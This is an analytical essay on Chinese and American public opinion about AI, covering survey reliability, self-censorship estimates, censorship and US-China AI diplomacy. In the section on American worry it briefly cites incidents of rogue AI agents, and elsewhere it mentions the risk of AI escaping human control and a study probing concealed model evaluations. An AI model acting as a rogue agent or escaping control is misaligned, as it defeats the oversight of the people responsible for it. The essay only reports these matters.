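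Small academic samples provide weaker evidence of Chinese opinion. Ziefle (2024) compared reactions to 71 statements about AI's future among 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, and found the Chinese group more optimistic about the benefits for society. Even if the 60 Chinese participants had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The result agrees with the larger surveys but adds little to their evidence.

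Better data would need a random sample. Lau and Nugroho wrote in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardized global data on AI attitudes existed yet, and that Gallup was asking its questions in more than 140 countries in 2026. A random sample of mainland China in a poll like that would be more useful than several more online panels, but it is much harder to get, partly for legal reasons.

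### What pollsters may ask

Chinese law requires anyone running a survey with political content to register it with the authorities, and allows only qualified institutions to carry it out, according to Jiang and Yang. Some topics are forbidden, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its license. Foreign organizations may not survey people on the mainland directly, so they have to hire a licensed local institution, and each social survey project needs its own approval.

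Researchers also depend on officials for the best samples. The team behind the 2006 national survey that Jiang and Yang used needed government help to get census and household registration data and to reassure residents who were suspicious of the interviewers. Local staff did not fill in the questionnaires, but a resident introduced to an interviewer by a local official might well answer more cautiously. Online surveys avoid that problem but miss people who aren't on the panels.

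Permit rules probably distort which questions surveys ask more than how people answer them. A survey firm that could lose its license has good reason to ask about AI in shops, hospitals and offices but leave out AI in policing, which would keep respondents from choosing it as a worry. Among the Tsinghua and Peking University students, surveillance or loss of privacy was the most common first choice. The two researchers who ran that survey had not sought official approval and reported no trouble. Commercial pollsters would have more to lose by including the same option.

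The rules still allow some questions on sensitive subjects. The 2023 survey that Qualtrics ran asked directly about state surveillance and censorship, and Tsinghua's own security survey had an item on uncontrolled AI. Loss of control, which Chinese officials now discuss themselves, seems easier to ask about than the government's uses of AI. Only the survey firms know which questions they dropped before fieldwork.

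### Whether AI is a sensitive subject

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on attitudes to AI in China. The closest is *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to language models instead of people, to test whether it can reveal evaluations that don't appear in a model's direct answers. Whether Chinese respondents answer sincerely about AI therefore has to be judged from indirect evidence, which may not settle the question.

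There are reasons to expect some respondents to conceal their views. In 2017 the state set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and The New York Times reports that its later "AI+" plan aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Any respondent who follows the news knows which answer the government would like. National pride also encourages favorable answers, even from respondents who aren't afraid to criticize AI. When the Chinese video generator Seedance 2.0 came out, a hashtag about foreigners praising it was among the most popular on Chinese social media.

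Knowing the approved answer isn't enough to make people lie unless they think another answer is likely to get them into trouble. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes what happened to Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticized facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and, more recently, a proposed national online identity system. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account, and state media attacked Lao. But ticking "more drawbacks than benefits" on a phone, in a survey about AI products, is a much smaller act than a prominent person publicly criticizing state surveillance under their own name.

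Chinese respondents do give critical answers about AI, and not only about jobs. In The Star's *Survey* (2021), a poll of 1,515 anonymous residents by the think tank of the *Beijing News*, a state newspaper, 87% opposed facial recognition in commercial areas. But these respondents were criticizing businesses, which the government does too. They might have been more guarded about police cameras.

Sensitivity therefore seems to depend on who would take the blame. Complaining about employers, swindlers and shopkeepers is fairly safe, but complaining about the state's own systems is less so. Most international survey questions on AI, such as whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, are closer to the safe end. The student survey offers slight support for this. The researchers paid students through WeChat, which could have made them nervous, but one researcher's impression was that they were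 casual about it and mostly amused that anyone was doing a survey.

The 2023 Qualtrics survey comes closest to measuring self-censorship. Each participant read a short story about a fictional character, Xiao Zhang, in one of nine versions that mentioned surveillance, censorship, both or neither. Participants then rated digital control as if they were Xiao Zhang, and separately rated the government's digital policies in their own lives. Their ratings of the real policies were 4.9% more favorable on average. If people felt freer to criticize on behalf of a fictional character, that difference is a rough estimate of self-censorship, and it is small given that digital control is a much more sensitive subject than chatbots. The estimate could be too low, because some people may have been careful about the story as well. Or the difference may not reflect concealment at all, since people often find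 reasons to accept a policy they have to live with.

*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) similarly notes recent evidence that preference falsification may be more limited than scholars assumed, and that direct questions sometimes do better than list experiments. But that evidence comes largely from Russia and from comparisons across countries, so it offers only weak reassurance about China, where people skip political questions unusually often.

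### How much misreporting it would take

Let *t* be the true share of people with a positive view of AI, and let *f* be the fraction of everyone else who claim to have one. The share who state a positive view, *p*, is then

p = t + (1 − t) × f

If the true share were 45%, roughly the American level, a stated share of 85% would require *f* to be (0.85 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.73, meaning that nearly three in four people without a positive view claimed to have one.

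Surveys on support for the Party and its leadership make that more plausible. The two from 2020 found the largest bias that anyone has measured in China. The researchers put the average overstatement at 28.5 points in one passage and 25.5 in another, while USC Dornsife, their college at the University of Southern California, describes it as "up to" 28.5. The larger figure can be applied to AI in two obvious ways.

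The simple way is to subtract it. That leaves 56.5% with a truly positive view, still a majority.

The other way is to assume that people hide doubts about AI as often as they hide doubts about the leadership. In June 2020, 94% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership. Subtracting 28.5 points gives 65.5%, which leaves 34.5% who did not support it. The share of doubters who hid their doubts, *f*, is therefore 0.285 / 0.345, or about 0.83. Since t = (p − f) / (1 − f), a stated share of 85% would mean a true share of about 14%.

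The same finding about the Party, applied to AI in two ways that both look reasonable, implies that either 56.5% or 14% of Chinese people are positive about AI. Subtraction assumes that the share of the whole population that misreports is the same for both subjects, while the second method assumes that the share of doubters who misreport is the same. The second method relies entirely on the 15% who openly decline to give a positive answer. With *f* at 0.83, it counts each of them as nearly six people, so a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. Replacing 28.5 with the researchers' other figure, 25.5, raises the second method's result from 14% to 21%, and the subtraction result only from 56.5% to 59.5%.

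The researchers also did not measure 94% and 65.5% as a pair, because the 28.5-point difference between them is an average over several questions. The list estimate for Xi himself was between 65% and 70%. The table uses the pairs they did measure, along with three from Nicholson and Huang's 2018 survey, and shows what a stated 85% on AI would mean if AI were as sensitive as each of these subjects.

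| Subject | Stated | List estimate | Implied *f* | 85% after subtracting the gap | 85% after applying *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for Xi's leadership (2020) | 94% | 65–70% | 0.80–0.83 | 56–61% | 13–25% |
| Government works for the people (2020) | 91% | about 65% | 0.74 | 59% | 42% |
| China's system of government is best (2020) | 86% | just over 50% | 0.71 | 50% | 47% |
| Trust in central government (2018) | 90.4% | 76.7% | 0.59 | 71% | 64% |
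| Removing the presidential term limit (2018) | 59.6% | 37.0% | 0.36 | 62% | 77% |
| Trust in local government (2018) | 72.3% | 67.0% | 0.16 | 80% | 82% |

The subtraction column never goes below 50%, whereas the last column runs from 13% to 82%. The methods can give very different readings of the same result, as they do for the term limit. Its 23-point gap is one of the larger ones, but the implied rate of concealment is modest because so many respondents openly withheld their support.

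Answers to other AI questions help to rule out the top rows. If *f* were 0.83, at least 83% of any sample would state a positive view, even if nobody held it. But only 68% of Gillespie and colleagues' Chinese respondents said they were willing to trust AI, and 69% said its benefits outweighed its risks. Concealment about AI in that study therefore can't have been as common as concealment about Xi was in 2020, nor can it have reached the 0.73 needed to hide an American level of optimism. The limit is lower still in the job surveys, where more than half of respondents admitted worrying that AI would take their work, so fewer than half of the worried can have denied it.

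This test is not conclusive. About a fifth of the Chinese respondents in Gillespie and colleagues' study rated neither the benefits nor the risks as greater, and a cautious critic could have answered this way instead of claiming to be positive. People could also conceal their views more on some AI questions than on others.

I take "less sensitive than Xi" to mean that AI's sensitivity falls somewhere between that of trust in the central government and trust in local government, which would put the true figure at about 64% to 82%.

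A general question about AI mentions no leader or policy, and people complain about AI's effects fairly openly, much as they do about local officials. These values of *f* are based on list experiments with wide margins of error, so the range is only a rough guide. Even its lower end is about 20 points above the American figure, so misreporting could explain part of the difference between the two countries but probably not most of it.

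### Positive answers that express fear

People can answer a survey sincerely and still mean something different from what the pollster assumes. Zilan Qian's Asterisk essay on the "last bus" mentality traces the fear of being left behind partly to how people explained the layoffs of the 1990s. The state presented them as unavoidable, and neighbors who had done well blamed other people's failures on laziness. In 2019 a leading state newspaper was still warning that when the era discards you, "it will not even say goodbye."

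Qian finds that people in China take part in large numbers each time something new comes along. Around 2000, crowds gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases together. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands lined up outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones. The government had warned several times about the program's security, so the people in line were not simply doing what the state wanted.

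People may have both motives for using mobile payment. It is convenient, and people who refuse it can't pay in most shops. Someone who calls it beneficial could be thinking of either fact. Respondents may also be thinking of the country rather than themselves. The economist Huihua Nie has compared the layoffs of 1998 to major surgery without which the patient would have died, and a person could similarly see AI as good for China but painful for them. Qian sees no contradiction between the 95% who are willing to accept AI and the 49% who believe it will replace jobs.

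The argument is persuasive about what the polls can't show, but its account of what respondents feel is harder to confirm because almost any positive answer fits it. Pollsters could test that account by asking whether people would still use AI if nobody else did, or whether they would prefer it to spread more slowly. A respondent driven by fear of missing out should say no to the first question and yes to the second.

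People outside China also have mixed feelings about AI. Ipsos found in 2026 that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often felt both. Fear of being left behind may help explain why people with these mixed feelings give more favorable answers in China than in the United States, but the history of the 1990s can't explain similar optimism in India.

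Wording also makes the surveys harder to interpret. Qian points out that "trusting AI" could mean trusting the technology, its output, or the opportunities it might bring. Translation can change the meaning too. The survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students used the Chinese for "frontier AI" where English-speaking researchers would write "transformative AI", because "frontier AI" was the more familiar phrase. The Ipsos question is about products and services, so a favourable answer doesn't show whether the respondent thinks anyone could shut down a runaway model.

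### Opinions formed without the critics

Wang gives a different reason not to take the polls at face value, arguing that China's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, asking whether China was becoming an "AI island", and warning of falling quality in creative work. The New York Times reports that posts about self-driving car crashes have also disappeared, and that state media have likened taxi drivers' fears to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

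China also lacks organized opposition to AI. In the United States, unions, parents' groups, environmental campaigners and lawyers turn private worries about AI into lawsuits and political pressure. Since 2012 the Chinese government has shut down most of the independent groups that could do the same. Using experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion, Xu (2023) found that digital surveillance suppresses political participation. Xu argues that this surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because people hardly notice it.

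If Wang is right, a list experiment would not uncover the problem, because respondents would be reporting their real opinions, formed without much of the criticism that Americans hear. Experiments show that this missing information affects opinion. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Kostka, 2022) reports a survey of 750 college students in three regions about the social credit system, which collects data on people's conduct and can penalize them for it. Support fell significantly among students who learned how the state could use the system for repression. In the 2023 experiment with Xiao Zhang, people who read about surveillance or censorship also became less favorable toward it, at least within the story.

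These results need careful interpretation, because studies in Germany and the United States have also found that telling people about a technology's dangers lowers their support for it. But the Chinese state has much more influence than democratic governments do over whether people hear about those dangers. American opinion is not a neutral standard either, because it formed amid constant publicity about AI disasters, some of it from companies with products to sell.

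Censorship also restricts discussion of severe AI risk less than discussion of some other AI topics. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 pieces in mainland media about four Western essays on advanced AI, including "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness". The summaries were credible and conveyed the urgency of the originals, but they often avoided discussing competition between China and the United States or control by the Party. Chinese readers can therefore learn that AI might escape human control, but they are less likely to read about the rivalry that makes it hard for either government to slow AI development.

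This suggests that censorship explains muted concern about state surveillance better than it explains the modest ranking of uncontrolled AI in Tsinghua's security survey. Censorship has not silenced everyone, either. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analyzed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from August 2023 to January 2025. Official and corporate accounts mostly wrote about compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and relied heavily on satire, which a five-point agreement scale cannot record.

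### Gains that people can see

The simplest explanation for the favorable answers is that many of the people who gave them have found AI useful. By early 2026, driverless taxis were running in more than a dozen Chinese cities, and medical chatbots were helping patients avoid long hospital lines. Chinese companies had built AI assistants into the apps people already used for maps and shopping, and most of the leading models were free. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told The New York Times that people find these tools interesting and useful, and that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. The surveys on jobs suggest that such dangers feel less remote to workers than Bai Guo supposes.

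Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real and gives reasons for it. China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and 50,000 kilometers in 2025. It went from cash to mobile payment, skipping credit cards, and people who had never held a bank card began paying by phone. Someone who lived through those changes can be hopeful about the next technology without being influenced by fear or censorship.

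The effects of experience and state control on survey answers are sometimes hard to separate. Some Chinese parents told a newspaper that they let their children use AI toys and teaching tools because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. Their confidence is sincere, but it depends on what they know about how well the rules work. A Chinese feminist group recently said that tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes were circulating openly on social media, and that its attempts to have the images taken down had failed. Parents who never see such reports have less reason to doubt the safeguards, and could honestly tell a pollster that they trust them.

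## Whether public opinion shapes governments' AI diplomacy

Even if most Chinese people answer questions about AI sincerely, their opinions can affect an international agreement only if the officials negotiating it have a reason to care. The same is true of Americans' opinions. Political scientists offer two main reasons. Leaders need enough support at home to carry out a deal, and they may lose support if they abandon a public commitment.

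### Deals that have to survive at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described talks between governments as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with those at home who could block the result, such as legislators, ministries and companies. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the range of deals that would win enough support in a country. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

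Suppose Washington and Beijing are discussing inspections of each other's AI laboratories, rated by intrusiveness from 0 (no inspections) to 10 (unrestricted access). In this invented example, Americans would accept anything from 3 to 6, because they would not trust China under weaker inspections and would fear spying under stronger ones. China's leaders could accept anything from 0 to 4. The negotiators could then sign any deal from 3 to 4.

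Public worry can help or hurt an agreement, depending on whether people fear AI or the other country. If Americans become more afraid of AI, having no deal looks worse to them, so they might accept anything from 2 to 8, and the overlap with China's range grows to between 2 and 4. If they become more distrustful of China instead, they might insist on at least 5, which makes a deal impossible.

Opposition at home can also strengthen a negotiator. If the American side can show that the Senate would reject the terms China prefers, China may accept terms less favorable to it. But a negotiator who exaggerates the opposition may lose a deal that was available.

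Climate talks show how domestic opposition can defeat a deal. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries without also binding developing ones, including China. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never submitted it for ratification. An AI agreement that restricted American companies more than Chinese ones would probably meet the same objection.

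A US president can avoid a Senate vote with an executive agreement, though the next president can easily cancel it. In China, the legislature would not reject a treaty that the Party leadership supported. Senior Party figures, ministries, the armed forces and perhaps large companies could block one. Ordinary citizens matter mainly if these groups fear public anger.

### The price of backing down

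An audience cost is the support that leaders lose at home when they abandon a public commitment. James Fearon, who developed the idea in 1994, argued that elected leaders lose more support this way, which gives foreign governments more reason to believe their threats. The same reasoning applies to promises. If a president publicly promised that no American company would train a model above an agreed size, Beijing could put some trust in the promise because the president would lose support at home by breaking it.

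Public opinion can deter a government from breaching an AI agreement only if voters notice the breach and mind it. Companies could train a model in secret, and few voters could judge whether a training run had exceeded a technical limit.

Audience costs can also make an agreement harder to reach. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) notes President Trump's declaration that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Supporters who took that literally could see any cap on American models as a retreat.

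Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that leaders without elections can also face audience costs, meaning punishment at home for backing down from a threat. This requires that senior insiders can punish the leader, that they dislike seeing the leader back down, and that foreign governments can tell punishment is possible. Weeks examined military disputes since the Second World War and measured how often the target of a threat responded with military action. Targets did so about as often when threatened by single-party states as by democracies, and more often when threatened by personal dictatorships, where nobody could easily punish the leader.

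The removal of the presidential term limit in 2018 and Xi's dismissals of senior officials make it harder to believe that insiders could punish him for breaking an AI agreement. This weakens the argument that having a single ruling party lets China's leaders make credible commitments.

Chinese citizens also react when their government fails to follow through on threats. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded randomly chosen respondents of different recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. However, vague tough talk raised approval even when the government then took no action. Approval also rose when the government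 justified restraint by pointing to future success.

If the Chinese public reacts to AI as it does to territorial disputes, Chinese leaders could boast about AI in general terms and later accept limits without much public disapproval. A specific pledge, such as never letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory, would be harder to withdraw. Leaders could also present an agreement as a pause that lets China succeed later. These are guesses, because territorial disputes provoke far stronger feelings than AI does.

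The Chinese government can also decide how visible public anger becomes. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Weiss compared two crises with the United States. Beijing allowed large protests in 1999 after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, which made it politically risky to appear weak. It prevented protests in 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided, and so kept more room to compromise. Officials could likewise allow or prevent protests over American AI policy.

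### Chinese officials and anger about jobs

The best evidence that Chinese officials respond to citizens comes from an experiment with requests for welfare payments. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu posted messages on the websites of 2,103 county governments in which a person in financial difficulty asked how to get public assistance. They randomly varied one sentence of the message. About a third of counties replied to the basic version. The reply rate was roughly 8 to 10 percentage points higher when the writer mentioned possible collective action or threatened to complain to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member did not clearly raise the reply rate.

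Local officials respond more when ignoring someone might cause trouble. The outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan fits this pattern. A taxi company's letter in June 2024 dealt more with ride-hailing apps than with robotaxis, Sheehan says, but he also heard that drivers had paralyzed the robotaxi service by repeatedly booking cars and canceling them. He could find no record of this protest and says it may be a rumor. But he thinks it would help explain why a brief online controversy had such an effect on officials, because the Party pays close attention to collective action over economic grievances.

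The policy response took more than two years. The government first asked for assessments of AI's risks to employment. A national standard then explained how to carry them out, but the assessments were not mandatory. In January 2026 the labor ministry promised documents on AI and jobs, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete.

The State Council's call for prudence in labor-intensive industries came in guidelines issued on October 23, 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) describes 18 tasks in six areas, including better social security for people in flexible work and early warnings of job losses. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the guidelines prioritize AI in sectors that are dangerous or short of workers. According to Farquharson, earlier official documents had discussed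 the risk to jobs, but such a clear call from an authoritative body to slow adoption was new.

Xinhua's English summary leaves out the passage about labor-intensive industries. It is therefore unlikely that officials wrote the passage mainly to impress foreigners.

The guidelines are good evidence that officials worry about the issue, but less clear evidence that public opinion is the cause. Farquharson finds that almost all Chinese economists expect AI to hurt employment in the near term. Many also fear that job losses will reduce spending, which would push firms to cut costs by replacing still more workers. Officials who listened only to economists would have had reason to write much the same guidelines. But Sheehan heard accounts that the Wuhan affair mattered too, so public anger probably played some part.

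The guidelines cover how quickly employers use AI but don't limit how quickly companies develop stronger models, and they tell universities to expand AI programs "at an exceptional pace". Chinese citizens are more worried about jobs than about losing control of AI, so even fully addressing their concerns would give the government little reason to seek an agreement on frontier AI.

### Three years of American worry

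American public opinion has changed AI policy less than its strength would suggest. In August 2025, soon after the White House published an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation, a survey by the University of Maryland's CISSM asked Americans about five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties favored all five, although respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. The administration continued to favor light-touch regulation.

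Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared government policies with the preferences of people in seven countries. The American approach emphasizes innovation, rules written by companies, and national freedom of action. Of the approaches they considered, it was the furthest from what the public wanted, and it didn't match Americans' own preferences either.

One reason may be that some voters see no difference between the parties on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any policy area it tested. The share was 22% among both Democrats and Republicans. A voter who wants stricter rules but expects the same from both parties has no reason to choose between them on that issue.

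Policy did change in September 2026, when Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House accord and lawmakers of both parties were proposing bills. But Americans' concern about AI had been steady in Pew's polls since 2023, so incidents involving rogue AI agents are a better explanation for the sudden change than public opinion. Public concern probably still helped, because it meant that politicians who wanted to act after the incidents had little to fear from voters.

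The Chinese government acted on a worry that threatened public order and that it could address without slowing AI research. The demands that the US government resisted would have cost leading US companies more. These two cases therefore do not show that the Chinese government listens to its citizens more than the US government does.

### Rivalry and trust

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many do not feel strongly about it. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and the gap was larger between people aged 65 and over (56%) and those under 30 (26%).

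Question wording matters here too. In Pew's survey, a combined 77% considered AI leadership at least somewhat important. In a survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, only 54% called "winning the AI race" very or somewhat important. Respondents could also answer that AI is not a race, and Democrats and members of Generation Z chose that answer more often than they called winning a top priority.

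Many Americans also think their country is behind. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were equal, and 33% were unsure. The belief that China leads could make Americans more eager to catch up, but it could also make them more open to a mutual limit, which would hold China back. Pew's survey does not show which reaction is more common.

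People in other countries have a similar impression. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, June 2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First, and says a clear majority in 11 of the countries believed China was ahead of the United States. "Clear majority" is probably too strong, because Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the figure for Canada, Britain and France at "at least 40%". The poll did not cover China. Both accounts report that China did worse on trust than on capability.

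Whether people trust China to regulate AI depends on where pollsters ask.

| Pew survey | Where | Trust China | Trust the United States | Trust the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Median of 25 countries | 27% | 37% | 53% |
| 2026 | Median of seven middle-income countries | 43% | 35% | 34% |

The 2025 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), and The News International reported the later ones. The rows cover different countries, so they do not show that trust in China rose by 16 points. They do suggest that neither Washington nor Beijing could expect the whole world to accept it as the natural choice to write AI rules. In 2026, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU.

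Americans and Chinese people distrust each other's countries but do not want to cut ties. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026) reports that 37% of Americans saw China as a rival, 21% saw it as an adversary, and a fifth called it a necessary strategic partner. Americans saw the threat from China as more economic than military, by 56% to 29%.

In a 2025 survey in China, only 17% of respondents considered the United States a friend, according to *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (Broomby, 2025). Majorities saw major threats in American economic competition (55%) and a possible conflict over Taiwan (57%). However, 61% wanted China to cooperate with the United States or limit American power as circumstances required. Respondents were more divided on China's place in the world, with 48% preferring a shared leadership role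 and 41% a dominant one.

*Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) also reports both support for good relations with the United States and suspicion of its intentions. In its September 2024 survey of 2,465 Chinese internet users aged 18 to 54, 69.6% agreed that friendly and peaceful relations with the United States were necessary for China's continued prosperity. It also cites a Tsinghua University poll in which 87.6% thought the United States was actively trying to limit China's development.

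Because of that suspicion, many Chinese people could see an American proposal to limit the most powerful models as another attempt to keep China behind, even if they worried about AI themselves. In surveys, they may be less candid about the United States than about AI, because questions about the United States concern foreign policy. It is hard to know which way this would bias their answers, since Beijing both condemns American pressure and calls for stable relations.

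### Whether worry favors cooperation

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising, and that this gives governments more room to cooperate. Its evidence includes the 2023 polls on a pause and one in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. The argument is plausible for the United States, but American polls are not evidence that China's leaders have more room too. Worried people might also want their country to win the race so that a rival does not control a dangerous technology.

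No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether Americans and Chinese people would accept a specific AI safety treaty with each other. CISSM's survey found that a bipartisan majority of Americans favored an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but such a treaty would not limit the development of stronger AI models. Gallup found majority support for developing AI in cooperation with other countries, but that could mean working with Britain rather than China.

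Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment comes closest to testing the connection between worry and cooperation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. To estimate how much each feature of a proposal affected people's choices, the researchers randomly varied whether it would promote safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

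Across all seven countries, a focus on safety made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, roughly four times the effect of making the rules international. Respondents in China preferred national rules, and their preference for safety was too small to rule out chance. Americans clearly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

People who saw AI as more of a risk preferred safety more strongly, but their views on international rules differed much less from other people's. A general belief that countries should solve global problems together, even if that means giving up some sovereignty, did predict support for international rules. Worry about AI therefore seems to make people want protection without making them much more interested in working with other governments to get it.

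People who prefer national rules may still accept an international agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated support for every combination of features and found fairly similar support in China, Europe and the United States for international rules that governments write to protect safety. But the experiment did not name a rival as the partner, and none of its three topics was frontier AI.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, offer evidence that worry about AI could favor a race. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Each additional point of perceived risk from AI on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support for these uses, although they had expected less support. The risks were lost jobs, lost control, manipulated voters and threats to humanity's existence.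 Perceived benefits had a much larger effect, at 0.45 points.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think that if AI is powerful and dangerous, their own army needs it before other armies get it. They also suggest that people who call AI risky may simply think it is important, and acknowledge that their data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. If fear of rivals were the main reason, people with little confidence in international rules should have been keener on military AI, but in their data these people were less keen. Some respondents may also choose high numbers on every scale, which would make unrelated opinions appear connected.

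A more direct test is to ask Americans to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more divided than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. This counts against the view that worried Americans mainly want to stay ahead of China. But the choice was hypothetical, and voters might answer differently after a Chinese breakthrough.

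In an earlier poll by the same firm, in March 2025, a majority of voters also supported keeping America's lead and holding back Chinese AI. A majority wanted stricter rules at home too. A president could satisfy both wishes without an international agreement, by regulating American companies and restricting exports to China.

Export controls are the issue on which American opinion could most easily obstruct an AI deal with China. American Compass found that 58% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, wanted a complete ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Chinese leaders have long complained about these controls, so their negotiators would probably ask for looser ones in return for accepting limits on AI. American voters might then like the agreement's safety rules but dislike what China wanted in exchange.

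Attitudes to China can change, however, and leaders may be able to change them. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that a majority of Americans favored cooperation and engagement with China, although Republicans still focused on limiting its rise. In 2026, after Trump had visited China, the Council again found majority support, including from a growing number of Republicans. Republican voters may have been following their president, in which case diplomacy was shaping opinion. The cost of the trade war may also have changed their minds, since Americans polled that spring wanted lower tariffs to keep prices down.

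## The record of international talks on frontier safety

Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed on a few principles for AI, on holding talks, and on a channel for warning each other about accidents. They have not agreed to limit what any company may build. The record of who asked for and negotiated each step is some of the best evidence of whose opinions counted.

### Bletchley and the nuclear understanding

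Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that AI should be safe and that many of its risks are "best addressed through international cooperation", a passage that MIRI quotes. They also accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm if people deliberately misused them or failed to control them.

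The declaration put no limits on AI development. Its main results were further summits and the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The political consensus did not last, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain declined to.

The timing of the Bletchley summit suggests that companies and experts did more than public opinion to prompt it. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later, about a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. Public worry could also have helped, since American concern about AI jumped that year. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, but there is no sign of public demand there, and few respondents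 in that year's Chinese poll supported a pause.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Xiao, Sun and colleagues treat this as the foundation for later cooperation in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a set of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. But the two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks planned for September 2026 as the first under Trump.

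The nuclear understanding is narrower than it appears, because it still allows AI in the systems around the weapons, such as those that detect incoming missiles. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and proposes that the two sides examine each step in the use of nuclear weapons and agree on red lines. Checking compliance would be difficult, because neither military wants to show the other how its nuclear systems work. Both leaders probably gave up little by making the promise, since neither had much reason to let a machine launch the weapons, and there is no sign that voters or citizens had asked for it.

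### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced an agreement to talk about AI but none on guardrails. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

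The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, under a heading about delivering for workers, farmers and industry. If the administration had believed voters wanted an AI agreement with China, it would have had good reason to publicize one, or at least the talks. The omission is consistent with polls in which Americans worry about AI but rarely name it as a top issue.

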